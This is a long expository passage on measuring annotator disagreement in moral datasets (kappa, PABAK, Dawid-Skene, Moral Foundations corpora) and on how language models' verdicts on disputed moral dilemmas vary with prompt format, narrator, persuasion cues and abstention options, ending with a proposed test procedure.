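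None of the sets described here is a large collection of disputed cases in which people judged whether something was cruel, exploitative or a betrayal. The mug survey comes closest, but it has only 31 stories and covers one of the three concepts. Twenty base cases for each concept, plus four variants of each case, would make 300 cases, far fewer than ETHICS has. Each case should have two questions, one about whether the thick word applies and one about whether the act was wrong. If the only question were about wrongness, a reader who thinks the psychologist's phone call would have been a justified betrayal would give the same answer as a reader who thinks it would have been no betrayal at all.

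## How moral datasets record disagreement between annotators

When annotators disagree about a case, researchers have to decide what to record. Usually, a few annotators label each text, and the researchers compute one aggregated label from their answers, often by majority vote. A file with only the aggregated label doesn't show whether the annotators voted five to nothing or three to two. The ETHICS dataset goes further and excludes most examples that divided its annotators.

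Annotators for the datasets below were not asked about cruelty or exploitation by name, but betrayal is half of a label that researchers have applied to tweets, Reddit comments and news articles. The label comes from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. It sorts moral concerns into "foundations", each with a virtue and a vice. The original five are care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

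### What the annotators looked for

*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) defines loyalty/betrayal as intuitions about cooperation within a group and competition with outsiders. The virtues include patriotism and self-sacrifice for the group, and the vices include abandonment, cheating and treason. Annotators marked comments that expressed this kind of concern but did not say whether they shared it.

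If a comment says that a nurse who reported her hospital's false death records stabbed her colleagues in the back, an annotator who admires the nurse should still apply the loyalty/betrayal label, because the commenter is accusing her of betrayal. Two annotators can therefore agree on the label while disagreeing about whether she betrayed anyone. The label also applies to text that doesn't mention betrayal. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) illustrates it with a post that urges people to stand with the troops. High agreement on this label would show that people recognise talk about loyalty, which is weak evidence that they would agree on who has betrayed whom.

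### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators, A and B, each read 100 texts and each mark 10 as being about betrayal. They overlap on five.

| | B marks it | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks it** | 5 | 5 |
| **A does not** | 5 | 85 |

They gave the same answer on 90 texts, so their raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each marked a tenth of the texts at random would also agree a great deal. Both would mark a given text 1% of the time and both would pass over it 81% of the time, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators filled:

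kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss's kappa is a related measure for larger groups of annotators.

Kappa tends to fall when a label is rare, even if raw agreement stays high. Some researchers therefore also report a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. With two possible labels, PABAK replaces the 82% agreement expected by chance with 50%, the agreement expected if both annotators labeled by coin toss. The same annotators then score (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

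Both figures are correct. PABAK is high because neither A nor B marked 85 of the texts, which presumably had nothing to do with betrayal. Kappa is much lower because they agreed on only five of the 15 texts that at least one of them marked. Those 15 matter more for judging whether people recognise the same texts as being about betrayal.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement rather than agreement. It divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected if all the answers were shuffled, and subtracts the result from 1. For A and B, this gives about 0.45, close to kappa. Alpha has the practical advantage of working even when annotators haven't labelled every item, which is one reason *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of moral judgements about "canceling", uses it. Large datasets usually have such gaps. In the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, the average annotator labelled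 about a seventh of the tweets, and some annotators had no tweets in common.

### Three scores for loyalty and betrayal

Skorski and Landowska report PABAK for all three corpora. The last column gives the raw agreement each score implies for a yes-or-no label.

| Corpus | Annotators | PABAK for loyalty/betrayal | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 23, trained | 0.62 | 81% |
| Reddit | 5 main annotators, trained | 0.82 | 91% |
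| News | 654 crowd workers | 0.38 | 69% |

Agreement scores for loyalty are high on Reddit, fairly high on Twitter and low in the news, but the Reddit score is high largely because few comments concerned loyalty. By majority vote, only 598 of the 16,123 Reddit comments expressed a concern about loyalty or betrayal, so annotators could agree on most comments by marking nothing. Trager and colleagues found that kappa was mostly low in their corpus and that only the adjusted scores were medium to high.

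Trager and colleagues chose their annotators partly for agreement. They trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then kept five based on their commitment and how well their labels matched other people's. They warned that pursuing agreement can suppress natural variation and encouraged annotators not to ignore their own beliefs, but selecting people who agree works against this.

About 13.6% of all annotations of tweets were positive for loyalty or betrayal, according to figures in *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026). Annotators who applied the label at random at that rate would agree on about 77% of tweets. If they actually agreed on 81%, kappa would be only about 0.19. This is a rough calculation, since the annotators labelled different tweets and used the label at different rates. But it fits the paper's finding that Krippendorff's alpha is noticeably lower for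 loyalty than for fairness, whereas PABAK is almost the same for both.

The news score is the hardest to interpret. The corpus has 73,001 annotations for 54,867 passages, so at least two thirds of the passages had only one annotator and cannot show disagreement. The annotators also recorded only the moral content they found, never its absence, so the PABAK for "any moral content" is a meaningless 1.00. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) compares the same three sources but gives no agreement rate for the news.

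### Inferring one hidden answer

Researchers who need a single label can do better than a majority vote if some annotators are more reliable than others. The best-known method dates from 1979 and bears the names of the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. It assumes that every text has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator reports it with characteristic errors. For a yes-or-no label it works like this:

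1. Start with a rough guess for each text, such as the share of annotators who marked it.
2. Treat the guesses as correct for the moment. Work out how common the label is, how often each annotator misses it, and how often each annotator marks a text that lacks it.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each text truly has the label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

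Suppose the estimates from step 2 are that one text in ten is about betrayal, and that each of five annotators misses half of these texts and wrongly marks 5% of the others. Two of the five mark a text. If it is about betrayal, the probability of that pattern of answers is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. If it isn't, the probability is 0.05² × 0.95³, or about 0.0021. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities of 10% and 90% gives 0.0031 and 0.0019, so the text has a 62% chance of being about betrayal.

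Three of the five annotators said no, but the best estimate is still yes, because these annotators miss real betrayal far more often than they report betrayal that isn't there. In the next round, each "no" counts as 62% of a miss.

The method is useful when annotators actually make errors, because it gives less weight to people who click at random and more to careful ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for annotators with systematic biases, and describes an extension that also estimates each item's difficulty. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes another extension, NUTMEG, which infers a separate answer for each demographic group and so at least allows the truth to differ between groups.

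### Models against human annotators

Skorski and Landowska used a version of the Dawid-Skene method to compare language models with people. They pooled more than 250,000 annotations of over 100,000 texts from the three corpora, then added one model at a time as another annotator. The three main models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all since surpassed by newer models. They told each model it was an expert in moral psychology and asked it to mark every foundation as present or absent.

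The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of the texts that truly had a label, compared with 52.7% for people. They wrongly applied the label to 16.1% of the texts that lacked it, compared with 10.1% for people. Skorski and Landowska conclude that people systematically overlook moral content and that models detect it more sensitively. But GPT-5 mini, which appears only in the news results, ranked slightly below the middle of the human annotators for loyalty.

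The ranking is based on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true cases an annotator finds and the share of other texts the annotator correctly leaves unmarked. On Reddit, Claude missed 8.7% of the loyalty comments and wrongly flagged 19.5% of the rest, while people on average missed 52.4% and wrongly flagged 5.4%. Balanced accuracy was therefore 86% for Claude and 71% for people.

If 40 of every 1,000 comments are truly about loyalty or betrayal, roughly their share by majority vote, Claude would mark about 224 comments, and about 37 of those marks would be correct. An average person would mark about 71, with about 19 correct. Claude would find nearly twice as many true cases, but about five in six of its marks would be wrong. Which annotator is better depends on the job. A moderator who will reread every flagged comment might prefer Claude, but a historian counting accusations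 of treason probably would not.

### Misses and narrower readings

All these error rates rest on the assumption that each text has one true label. If people reasonably disagree about what counts as betrayal, the rates can measure something other than error.

Two perfectly consistent readers could disagree about which of 100 comments describe betrayal. A broad reader, who counts any disloyalty to a group, might mark 20. A narrow reader, who counts only a breach of trust that somebody had reason to rely on, might mark 10 of those 20. If the inferred truth follows the broad reading, the narrow reader has missed half of the cases, which is close to the human average that Skorski and Landowska report. If it follows the narrow reading, the same answers give the narrow reader a perfect score and the broad reader a false-alarm rate of 11%. The inferred truth depends on the mix of annotators and the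 starting assumptions, neither of which is a reason to prefer one definition of betrayal.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied the Dawid-Skene method to two datasets in which dozens of people, or more than a hundred, had judged whether each item was safe or unsafe. The method assigned a probability above 99% to one answer for 92% of the items in the first dataset and 98% in the second. To reconcile this with the annotators' disagreement, it estimated that they recognised a truly safe item only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. Kohli interprets this as the method treating legitimate disagreement as incompetence, but acknowledges that someone who believes in a single right answer about safety could reply that the method worked correctly.

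Skorski and Landowska looked for independent evidence by picking posts in which a model had found much more moral content than people had. An outside expert agreed with the model on most of them. This is some evidence that the annotators missed moral content, since tired annotators surely overlook things. But a single expert may share the model's broad reading of what counts as moral, and posts selected this way reveal little about how often the model raises false alarms elsewhere.

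One of Skorski and Landowska's published examples is a comment about a therapist who seems to have passed on a confidence. The commenter calls this immoral and extremely disrespectful. Claude marked all five foundations, including loyalty/betrayal, but they say that no human annotator had detected any moral language. It seems unlikely that every annotator missed the word "immoral". If the comment comes from the Reddit corpus, as its style suggests, annotators may instead have chosen "thin morality", an extra category for moral judgements that do not clearly invoke any foundation. Someone who chose it would have noticed the condemnation but not classed it as an accusation of betrayal. In a comparison limited to the five foundations, that answer looks the same as finding no moral language.

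The best way to tell a miss from a narrower reading is to go back to the annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dataset whose annotators were consulted again, though for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their labels. Two months later they judged the pooled explanations without knowing whose they were. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation probably made a mistake, and one who accepts it probably meant the original label.

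Chew and colleagues also propose a test for the dataset as a whole. If most of the variation in these second judgements comes from the items, because some of them confuse everybody, it is fair to assume a single truth. If it comes from particular annotators, or from pairs who keep accepting each other's explanations, the annotators are more likely to hold different interpretations. Nobody appears to have run this test on the loyalty/betrayal label. The test would also require explanations for "no" answers, since those are the ones in dispute.

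### Keeping every annotator's answer

Researchers can store each annotator's answer and build models that predict how annotators differ, instead of inferring one true answer. Ren and colleagues did this with the Twitter corpus. They took BERT, a small language model from 2018, and added a layer that learned how each of the 23 annotators used the labels. They scored the model from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of the cases it flags that are correct.

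The extra layer raised the average score for predicting individual answers from 62.6 to 72.8. The score for betrayal rose from 39.0 to 50.9, still below the 64.1 for loyalty. Knowing who had labelled a tweet improved the predictions, which would not have happened if disagreement were random noise.

The larger gain in the betrayal score came from letting each annotator respond differently to the content of the tweets. A simpler version of the layer, which allowed for little more than some annotators being stricter than others, raised the score by only about two points. Some of the larger gain may reflect subject matter, because different clusters of annotators had worked on different tweets. An annotator's strictness also varied by topic. Two annotators who showed similar habits on care and harm had opposite habits on fairness.

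A model can also learn the distribution of annotators' answers directly, without tracking individuals. If three of four annotators mark a tweet as being about loyalty, the training target is 75% yes and 25% no, rather than the 100% yes that a majority vote would give. The training penalty, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of h × log(h/p) over the possible answers, where h is the share of annotators who chose an answer and p is the model's probability for it. For this tweet, the penalty is zero if the model gives "yes" a probability of 75%, and about 0.60 if it gives 99%. Training therefore discourages confidence that the annotators did not share.

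In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) tested whether this makes models uncertain about the same texts that divide people. They measured the uncertainty of both models and people by entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when two answers split evenly, and averaged it over all the labels. They used the Twitter and Reddit corpora and a third dataset of arguments labelled for human values such as politeness and honesty.

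For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, training on the full spread of annotators' votes raised the correlation between model and human entropy from 0.29 to 0.41 on Reddit and from 0.16 to 0.25 on the arguments. On Twitter it rose only from 0.505 to 0.535. The 0.505 came from a group of five models trained only on majority votes, so a model can learn quite a lot about which texts are contentious without seeing a split vote.

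The correlations are moderate, and the retrained models stayed unsure about many Reddit texts on which people agreed. The results also come from models that Falk and Lapesa had trained on the task. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the experiment did not cover large language models answering without such training, which is how most people use a chatbot.

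Falk and Lapesa also asked what made texts divisive. Features such as length, complexity and emotional tone explained about 18% of the variation in disagreement on Twitter, 10% on Reddit and 3% for the arguments. At least some of the disagreement on Twitter therefore comes from tweets that are hard to read, which has little to do with differing views of loyalty. The majority vote also represented some annotators much better than others, with F1 scores against individual annotators ranging from 49 to 75 on Twitter.

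Small panels limit what any of these models can learn. Most tweets in the corpus had three or four annotators. If the wider population splits 70 to 30 over a tweet, three people chosen at random will all agree 37% of the time, and the record will then show no dispute. Kohli estimated how many annotators are enough using a dataset with 100 judgements per item, again about whether one sentence follows from another. About 10 annotators per item were enough for a model to come close to the overall proportions, but it took 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagreed about. The numbers would probably differ for moral texts, but a study of disputed cases needs to know which items people disagree about, so three annotators per case are unlikely to be enough.

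Researchers can save annotators' time by predicting which cases will be disputed and concentrating on those. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of predicting disagreement about the values behind political and social arguments. Predicting each of four annotators' answers and then looking for differences achieved a best average F1 score of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.51 of random guessing. Training a model to predict disagreement directly reached 0.80. Collections of Reddit dilemmas that keep every vote offer a third way to find disagreement, because hundreds of readers may already have judged a single story.

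### Where models agree and where people agree

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) compares agreement among people with agreement among models on whether the same texts contain moralizing. It defines moralizing as invoking a moral value to support a demand. "We need a refugee cap to keep Germans safe" would count, but a neutral report of research on child poverty would not. As with the Moral Foundations corpora, annotators had to recognise a kind of language rather than judge an act.

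Five people and five models labelled 150 short German passages. Each model answered under seven prompts, which made 35 model answers per passage. The table gives the share of the 150 passages on which at least four fifths of a group chose the same label.

| Agreed label | Models | People | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moralizing | 41% | 22% | 21% |
| Not moralizing | 24% | 57% | 24% |

Models agreed more often that a passage was moralizing, while people agreed more often that one was not. Much of this difference arises because a group that applies a label more often will usually agree on it more often. The two students applied the label to 23–24% of passages, the three experts to 38% on average, and the models to 59%. The models' 35 answers are also not independent opinions, since each model contributed seven.

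The last column shows that whenever the models agreed that a passage was not moralizing, people agreed too, but when the models agreed that one was moralizing, people agreed only about half the time. The models and the people reached opposite conclusions on 12 passages, and the table implies that the models labeled all 12 as moralizing and the people labeled them as not moralizing. A later check classed 10 of the 12 as borderline cases that a reader could reasonably take either way.

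One passage that the models and the people judged differently is a letter to a newspaper about German penal orders, which let a court impose a penalty without a hearing. The writer says that most accused people need an oral hearing and that the reading of charges has become an undignified ritual. Thirty-three of the 35 model answers called this moralizing, and four of the five people disagreed. The writer makes a demand and uses some words of moral disapproval, but whether the disapproval supports the demand is a matter of interpretation, which the near-unanimity of the models does not settle.

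The same project also found signs that annotators miss things. When three experts reread test-set passages that earlier annotators had classed as neutral, they reclassified 278 of them as moralizing. The first annotators may have overlooked implied demands, or the experts may have come to use a broader definition after years on the project. Becker and colleagues suggest that everyday notions of moralizing are narrower than theirs. To find out which, someone would have to show the first annotators the demands the experts found and ask whether they had overlooked them or had seen them and thought they didn't count.

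## Asking a model for a verdict on a disputed case

People who take a survey usually judge each case once, but a researcher can put the same case to a language model hundreds of times, in any wording, and the answers will vary. The researcher has to choose whether to require a label or ask for open-ended advice, whether the label comes before or after the reasons, whether the model may decline to give a verdict, how many times to ask, and who narrates the case. Two models can seem to disagree about a case only because researchers asked them in different ways, or seem to agree because the format pushed both towards the same answer.

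### Four things that can look like doubt

Suppose a researcher asks a model twenty times whether the factory exploits its workers, and gets eleven yeses and nine noes. The answers vary because the model generates text one piece at a time, picking each at random but picking likelier pieces more often. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. At temperature zero nearly all the variation disappears, although the model has no more information about the factory than before.

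Another model might answer yes all twenty times but report only 60% confidence. A third might answer yes every time and add that half of all people would disagree. That is a claim about people's views, and it is compatible with a firm verdict, just as a convinced vegetarian can know that most people eat meat. A fourth might decline to answer, on the grounds that it needs more information or that a person should decide.

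A model that often declines to give a verdict may still be confident in its answer. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or hand the decision to a person. They inferred each model's expected accuracy from its behaviour. The estimate for Mixtral 8x7B was 97%, yet it tended to hand decisions over even when the prompt indicated high accuracy. GPT-5-mini usually acted on its predictions, although its estimate was only 80%.

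### Retelling the same quarrel

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how much the presentation of a dilemma changes a model's verdict. They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum about personal quarrels that ETHICS and *Scruples* also drew on. A separate model rewrote each post in eleven ways meant to leave the quarrel itself unchanged. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since surpassed, then made 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts. The four models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

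Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Point-of-view edits either retold the story in the third person or kept the first person and removed the forum's slang. Persuasion edits added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict across three runs of the original post. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, persuasion edits 10.8% and point-of-view edits 24.3%.

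A flip rate means little by itself, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently will also seem to flip after an edit that had no effect. The last column of the table gives the share of original posts on which a model gave different answers across three identical runs.

| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view edits | Identical runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
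| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits lies largely within the models' ordinary variation, but the last column isn't directly comparable with the flip rates. It counts a post if any of three runs differed, while a flip compares one new run with the majority of three earlier ones. Suppose a model gives one of two verdicts on a post nine times in ten. Three runs will fail to be unanimous 27% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from the majority of the first three only about 12% of the time. The last column therefore overstates the flips that chance would produce, perhaps by a factor of two. GPT-4.1's surface flips exceed it even without a correction, so surface edits probably did change some verdicts. The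 flips after point-of-view edits are far above the noise on either measure. A fairer baseline would be a fourth run of the untouched post, scored as if it were an edit.

The point-of-view flips are harder to interpret. The first-person edit, which flipped 21.3% of verdicts, replaced the forum's usual question, "Am I the asshole?", with "Am I at fault?". Someone who forgets to return a borrowed book is at fault without being an asshole, so some of these flips may be correct answers to a different question. The third-person edit flipped 27.3%. It called the narrator "the main person", so the post no longer reads like someone confessing or making excuses. Two reviewers checked 100 posts covering all types of edit and judged that every one preserved the core conflict, but a reader may still reasonably trust a confession more than a report.

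Flips were most common where the models were already inconsistent. The researchers ran 200 original posts fifteen times each and calculated the entropy of the verdicts, here scaled so that 1 means an even spread over all five:

normalised entropy = −Σ p log p / log 5

Here p is the share of runs that gave each verdict. If twelve of fifteen runs blame the narrator and three blame everyone, the entropy is about 0.31. The predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4, depending on the model. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped especially often. The paper gives their flip rate as 54% in one place and 30% in another, but both are far above the 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person.

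One such post came from a man whose girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine. She asked him to make her an Earl Grey, and he asked whether she was sure, which upset her. Three of the four models blamed no one. A persuasion edit meant to help him then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, lines of this kind slightly increased the share of verdicts against the narrator.

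### Labels, reasons and free advice

The format of the question also affected the verdicts. In the main experiment, the models gave a verdict, then explained it. On a sample of 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, which a developer writes before a conversation starts, changed 22.5%. Sending the post with no instructions, so that the model gave advice, changed 55%.

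The researchers tried these three alternatives on a larger sample of 1,200 original and edited posts. Models gave the same verdict on a post in all three only 35.7% of the time. Much of the mismatch came from the format that asked for advice without requiring a label. On the unedited posts, about 65% of verdicts stayed the same across the three formats that did require one.

These figures probably exaggerate how unstable verdicts on ordinary posts are. The sample contained equal numbers of posts for each of GPT-4.1's four main verdicts, so half came from the two groups with the least stable verdicts, those in which everyone or no one was at fault. Another model also had to convert the free-form advice into labels, which is difficult. Two people who labelled 100 of the replies chose the same label for only 66% of them, though for 89% they agreed on whether the reply blamed the narrator at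 all.

When the models gave free-form advice, they offered no verdict in 21% of cases, compared with 2% or fewer in the two alternative formats that asked for one. They blamed the narrator in 9% of cases, compared with 38% when the verdict came first. A person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel therefore seems much less likely to hear that they were wrong than a benchmark that forces a verdict would suggest.

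Models gave more verdicts of shared or no fault when asked for their reasons before the verdict (20.5%) than after it (15.2%). A model writes its answer in order, so reasons that follow the verdict cannot have influenced it and may only justify it. Reasons that come first can influence the verdict, but they don't make it more stable. Models that reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts when the format changed.

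### Yes-or-no questions and stray cues

A model's "no" can reflect a preference for doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking about 218 dilemmas in two mirrored ways. In one version, a friend will kill a badly injured deer only if you tell him to, and the model has to say whether you should. In the other, he is about to kill it, and the model has to say whether you should stop him. If a model answers no both times, the deer is left to suffer in the first version and killed in the second, so the answers don't show whether the model favors killing it.

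The rate of double noes ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. These rates are high partly because of how Lee and colleagues selected the dilemmas. On a random sample of the dilemmas they rejected, the average was 12%, compared with 30% on those they kept. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the double noes, though it sometimes produced more double yeses. The test concerns advice about what to do, and models may behave differently when they only classify an act as cruel or exploitative, but asking a mirrored question is still an easy check.

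Text around the case can also change a model's verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short irrelevant stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, over 30% less likely to choose the moral action. GPT-4.1 was mostly unaffected on Reddit dilemmas. They also asked each two-option question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so that a tendency to pick the first option wouldn't be mistaken for a moral view.

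Other people's opinions are a stronger cue. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On moral questions the models switched about 37% of the time, whether the cue pointed towards the benchmark's answer or away from it, and they switched more when asked to give reasons before answering. The equal rates are hard to interpret because, before any cue, the models matched the benchmark only half the time, no better than guessing. But a 37% switch rate is enough reason to keep phrases like "many critics say" out of the factory story.

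### Offering a coin

A forced choice hides hesitation, so some researchers give models a way to avoid choosing. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues did this in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), where models decided who should receive a single donated kidney. The team, mostly from Pennsylvania State University, presented the work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing (ETV Bharat, *Who Gets The Kidney?*, 2026).

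The researchers gave the models 14 pairs of patients described by age, number of dependents and drinks per day. Nine pairs differed in one feature and five in several. Each model received all 14 pairs in one conversation, and the researchers repeated this 60 times at temperature 1. People went against the majority choice 17.3% of the time when they had to pick a patient, and the models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time.

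The researchers then added the option "Flip a coin". The pairs and the human comparison come from the survey in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), in which 62 people each answered 15 questions with this option available. They chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. The models hardly ever chose it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

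Part of this decisiveness may come from asking all the questions in one conversation. When each pair was presented without the earlier ones, three models chose the coin slightly more often, and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it every time for two pairs that differed only in drinking. Getting the same answer many times also doesn't establish that a model has a settled preference. In one pair, both patients were 32 with two dependents, but one had one drink a day and the other had two. At temperature 1, GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker in all 60 conversations. In smaller batches at temperatures 0 and 2, it chose the heavier drinker every time, and five other models reversed in much the same way. Temperature is unlikely to be the cause, since the lowest and highest settings gave the same result. The batches may have differed in some other way.

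A newer study from the same group found almost the opposite about indecision. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models, in 19 configurations, which of two patients should get a kidney. One patient had a history of harmful behaviour, such as heavy drinking, and they were otherwise the same. Most configurations nearly always chose to decide randomly, while 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history. The models still preferred to decide randomly when the option was called "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the scenario, because only past behaviour separates the patients. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

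In the newer study, choosing the random option seems to reflect a firm view that drinking should not count, rather than indecision. The models rated the unfairness of deciding based on past behaviour at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

People who choose to toss a coin aren't always undecided, either. If they had no preference, their votes should split evenly when they are forced to choose, and the less popular patients in the survey by McElfresh and colleagues would have received about 23% of all votes. In a separate group that had to choose, these patients received only 17%. Many of those who would have tossed a coin probably favoured one patient but did not want to act on that preference. Hosseini similarly suggested to ETV Bharat that people may not want to accept responsibility for the outcome.

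How often a model abstains may also depend on which way of abstaining it is offered. Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever tossed a coin over the kidney, but in the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju it tended to hand decisions to a person even when the prompt indicated high accuracy. Those decisions concerned matters such as loans and hotel bookings, so the comparison is loose. Still, a study that reports how often models abstain should say which way of abstaining it offered.

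### A procedure for the factory case

The base case about the factory and its four variants make five stories. The procedure below asks 14 versions of the question about each story, 20 times each, which gives 1,400 answers per model.

| Question | Versions |
|---|---|
| Main question: label before or after reasons, two narrators, two mirrored wordings | 8 |
| Exact repeat of one main version | 1 |
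| Same version with only "yes" and "no" as options | 1 |
| Free advice, with each narrator | 2 |
| Label, then "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" | 1 |
| "How many of 100 adults would call this exploitative?" | 1 |

1. Start a new conversation for every answer, put nothing before the story, and record the model's exact version and temperature.
2. Tell each story once as an outsider and once as a worker, with the same facts. The owner would be a poor narrator, because he could not tell the variant in which he is mistaken about other factories' wages without revealing the mistake.
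3. Ask "Is the factory exploiting its workers?" in half of the main versions and "Is the factory's treatment of its workers free of exploitation?" in the other half. A "no" to the second counts as a verdict of exploitation.
4. Offer four answers: yes, no, "neither answer is clearly right", and "the story leaves out something I need". Reverse their order in half of the runs.
5. Have two people who don't know which model wrote the free advice label it, and let them record that it contains no verdict.

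A model has a stable verdict on a story if the same label wins at least 15 of the 20 answers in all eight main versions. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will reach 15 in a single version about 99% of the time, and one that picks between two labels with equal probability will do so about 4% of the time. The exact repeat shows how much the counts vary when nothing has changed. Two identical batches of 20 answers can differ by four or five by chance, so a difference of that size between formats means little. "Neither answer is clearly right" can also be a stable verdict if it meets the same threshold. Free-form advice counts against stability if it regularly contradicts the label, but not if it gives no verdict.

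A model can fail this test in several ways. Its answers may split 11 to 9 within a single version, in which case a comparison based on one answer per model would partly reflect chance. It may answer "no" to both mirrored questions. Or it may call the $6 wage exploitative 19 times out of 20 when the label comes first, and not exploitative 18 times out of 20 when the reasons come first. Its answers are then largely consistent within each format, but it has no verdict on the factory that holds across both. If two models agree about the factory in one format and both reverse in the other, their agreement is at least partly due to the format.

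Even then, raising the wage from $6 to $16 may make a model less likely to answer "exploitative", whichever version it is given. If so, researchers could compare models on how much the wage changes their answers, but not on whether they judge a $6 wage exploitative.

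## Comparing model answers with the spread of human answers

Suppose 55 of 100 people call a man's behaviour in a family quarrel acceptable and 45 call it unacceptable. A model judges the quarrel 20 times and answers "acceptable" every time. Researchers often score a model by how often its label matches the majority of human annotators, as *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) does in part, and they would mark this model right. But it missed the human proportion by 45 percentage points, because it answered "acceptable" 100% of the time and only 55% of people did. A second model that answered "acceptable" nine times out of 20 would miss by only 10 points, but it would be marked wrong because most of its answers matched the minority view.

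A high correlation can hide the same failure. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which average moral ratings from models and people correlated almost perfectly. The models' ratings still differed from the human averages on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range.

### Measuring the distance

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared whole distributions of verdicts. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on the Reddit forum that ETHICS and *Scruples* also drew on. They kept only the replies that blamed the poster alone or the other side alone, and relabelled these verdicts "unacceptable" and "acceptable" respectively.

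Models train on a lot of Reddit text, so they might repeat a memorized verdict instead of judging the case. To reduce this risk, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post as a neutral, self-contained dilemma. They then asked the model three times whether each retelling seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

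Each of ten models judged a dilemma as many times as people had, giving a verdict and a short reason each time. The distance for a dilemma is the gap between two proportions:

distance = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model answers that were "acceptable"|

At temperature 1, the average distance was 0.25 for GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models, though an appendix lists 0.29 to 0.33 for the individual Claude models. A panel that mixed answers from all the models did best, at 0.22.

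For comparison, a model that always gave the majority's verdict would score about 0.25, because the dilemmas are spread almost uniformly from an even split to unanimity and the minority makes up about a quarter of the judgments on average. A model that ignored the story and tossed a coin 32 times would score about 0.26.

| Way of answering | Average distance | Distance near an even split |
|---|---|---|
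| Always the majority verdict (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Coin toss (calculated) | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| GPT models | 0.25 | about 0.34 |
| Panel of models | 0.22 | about 0.30 |

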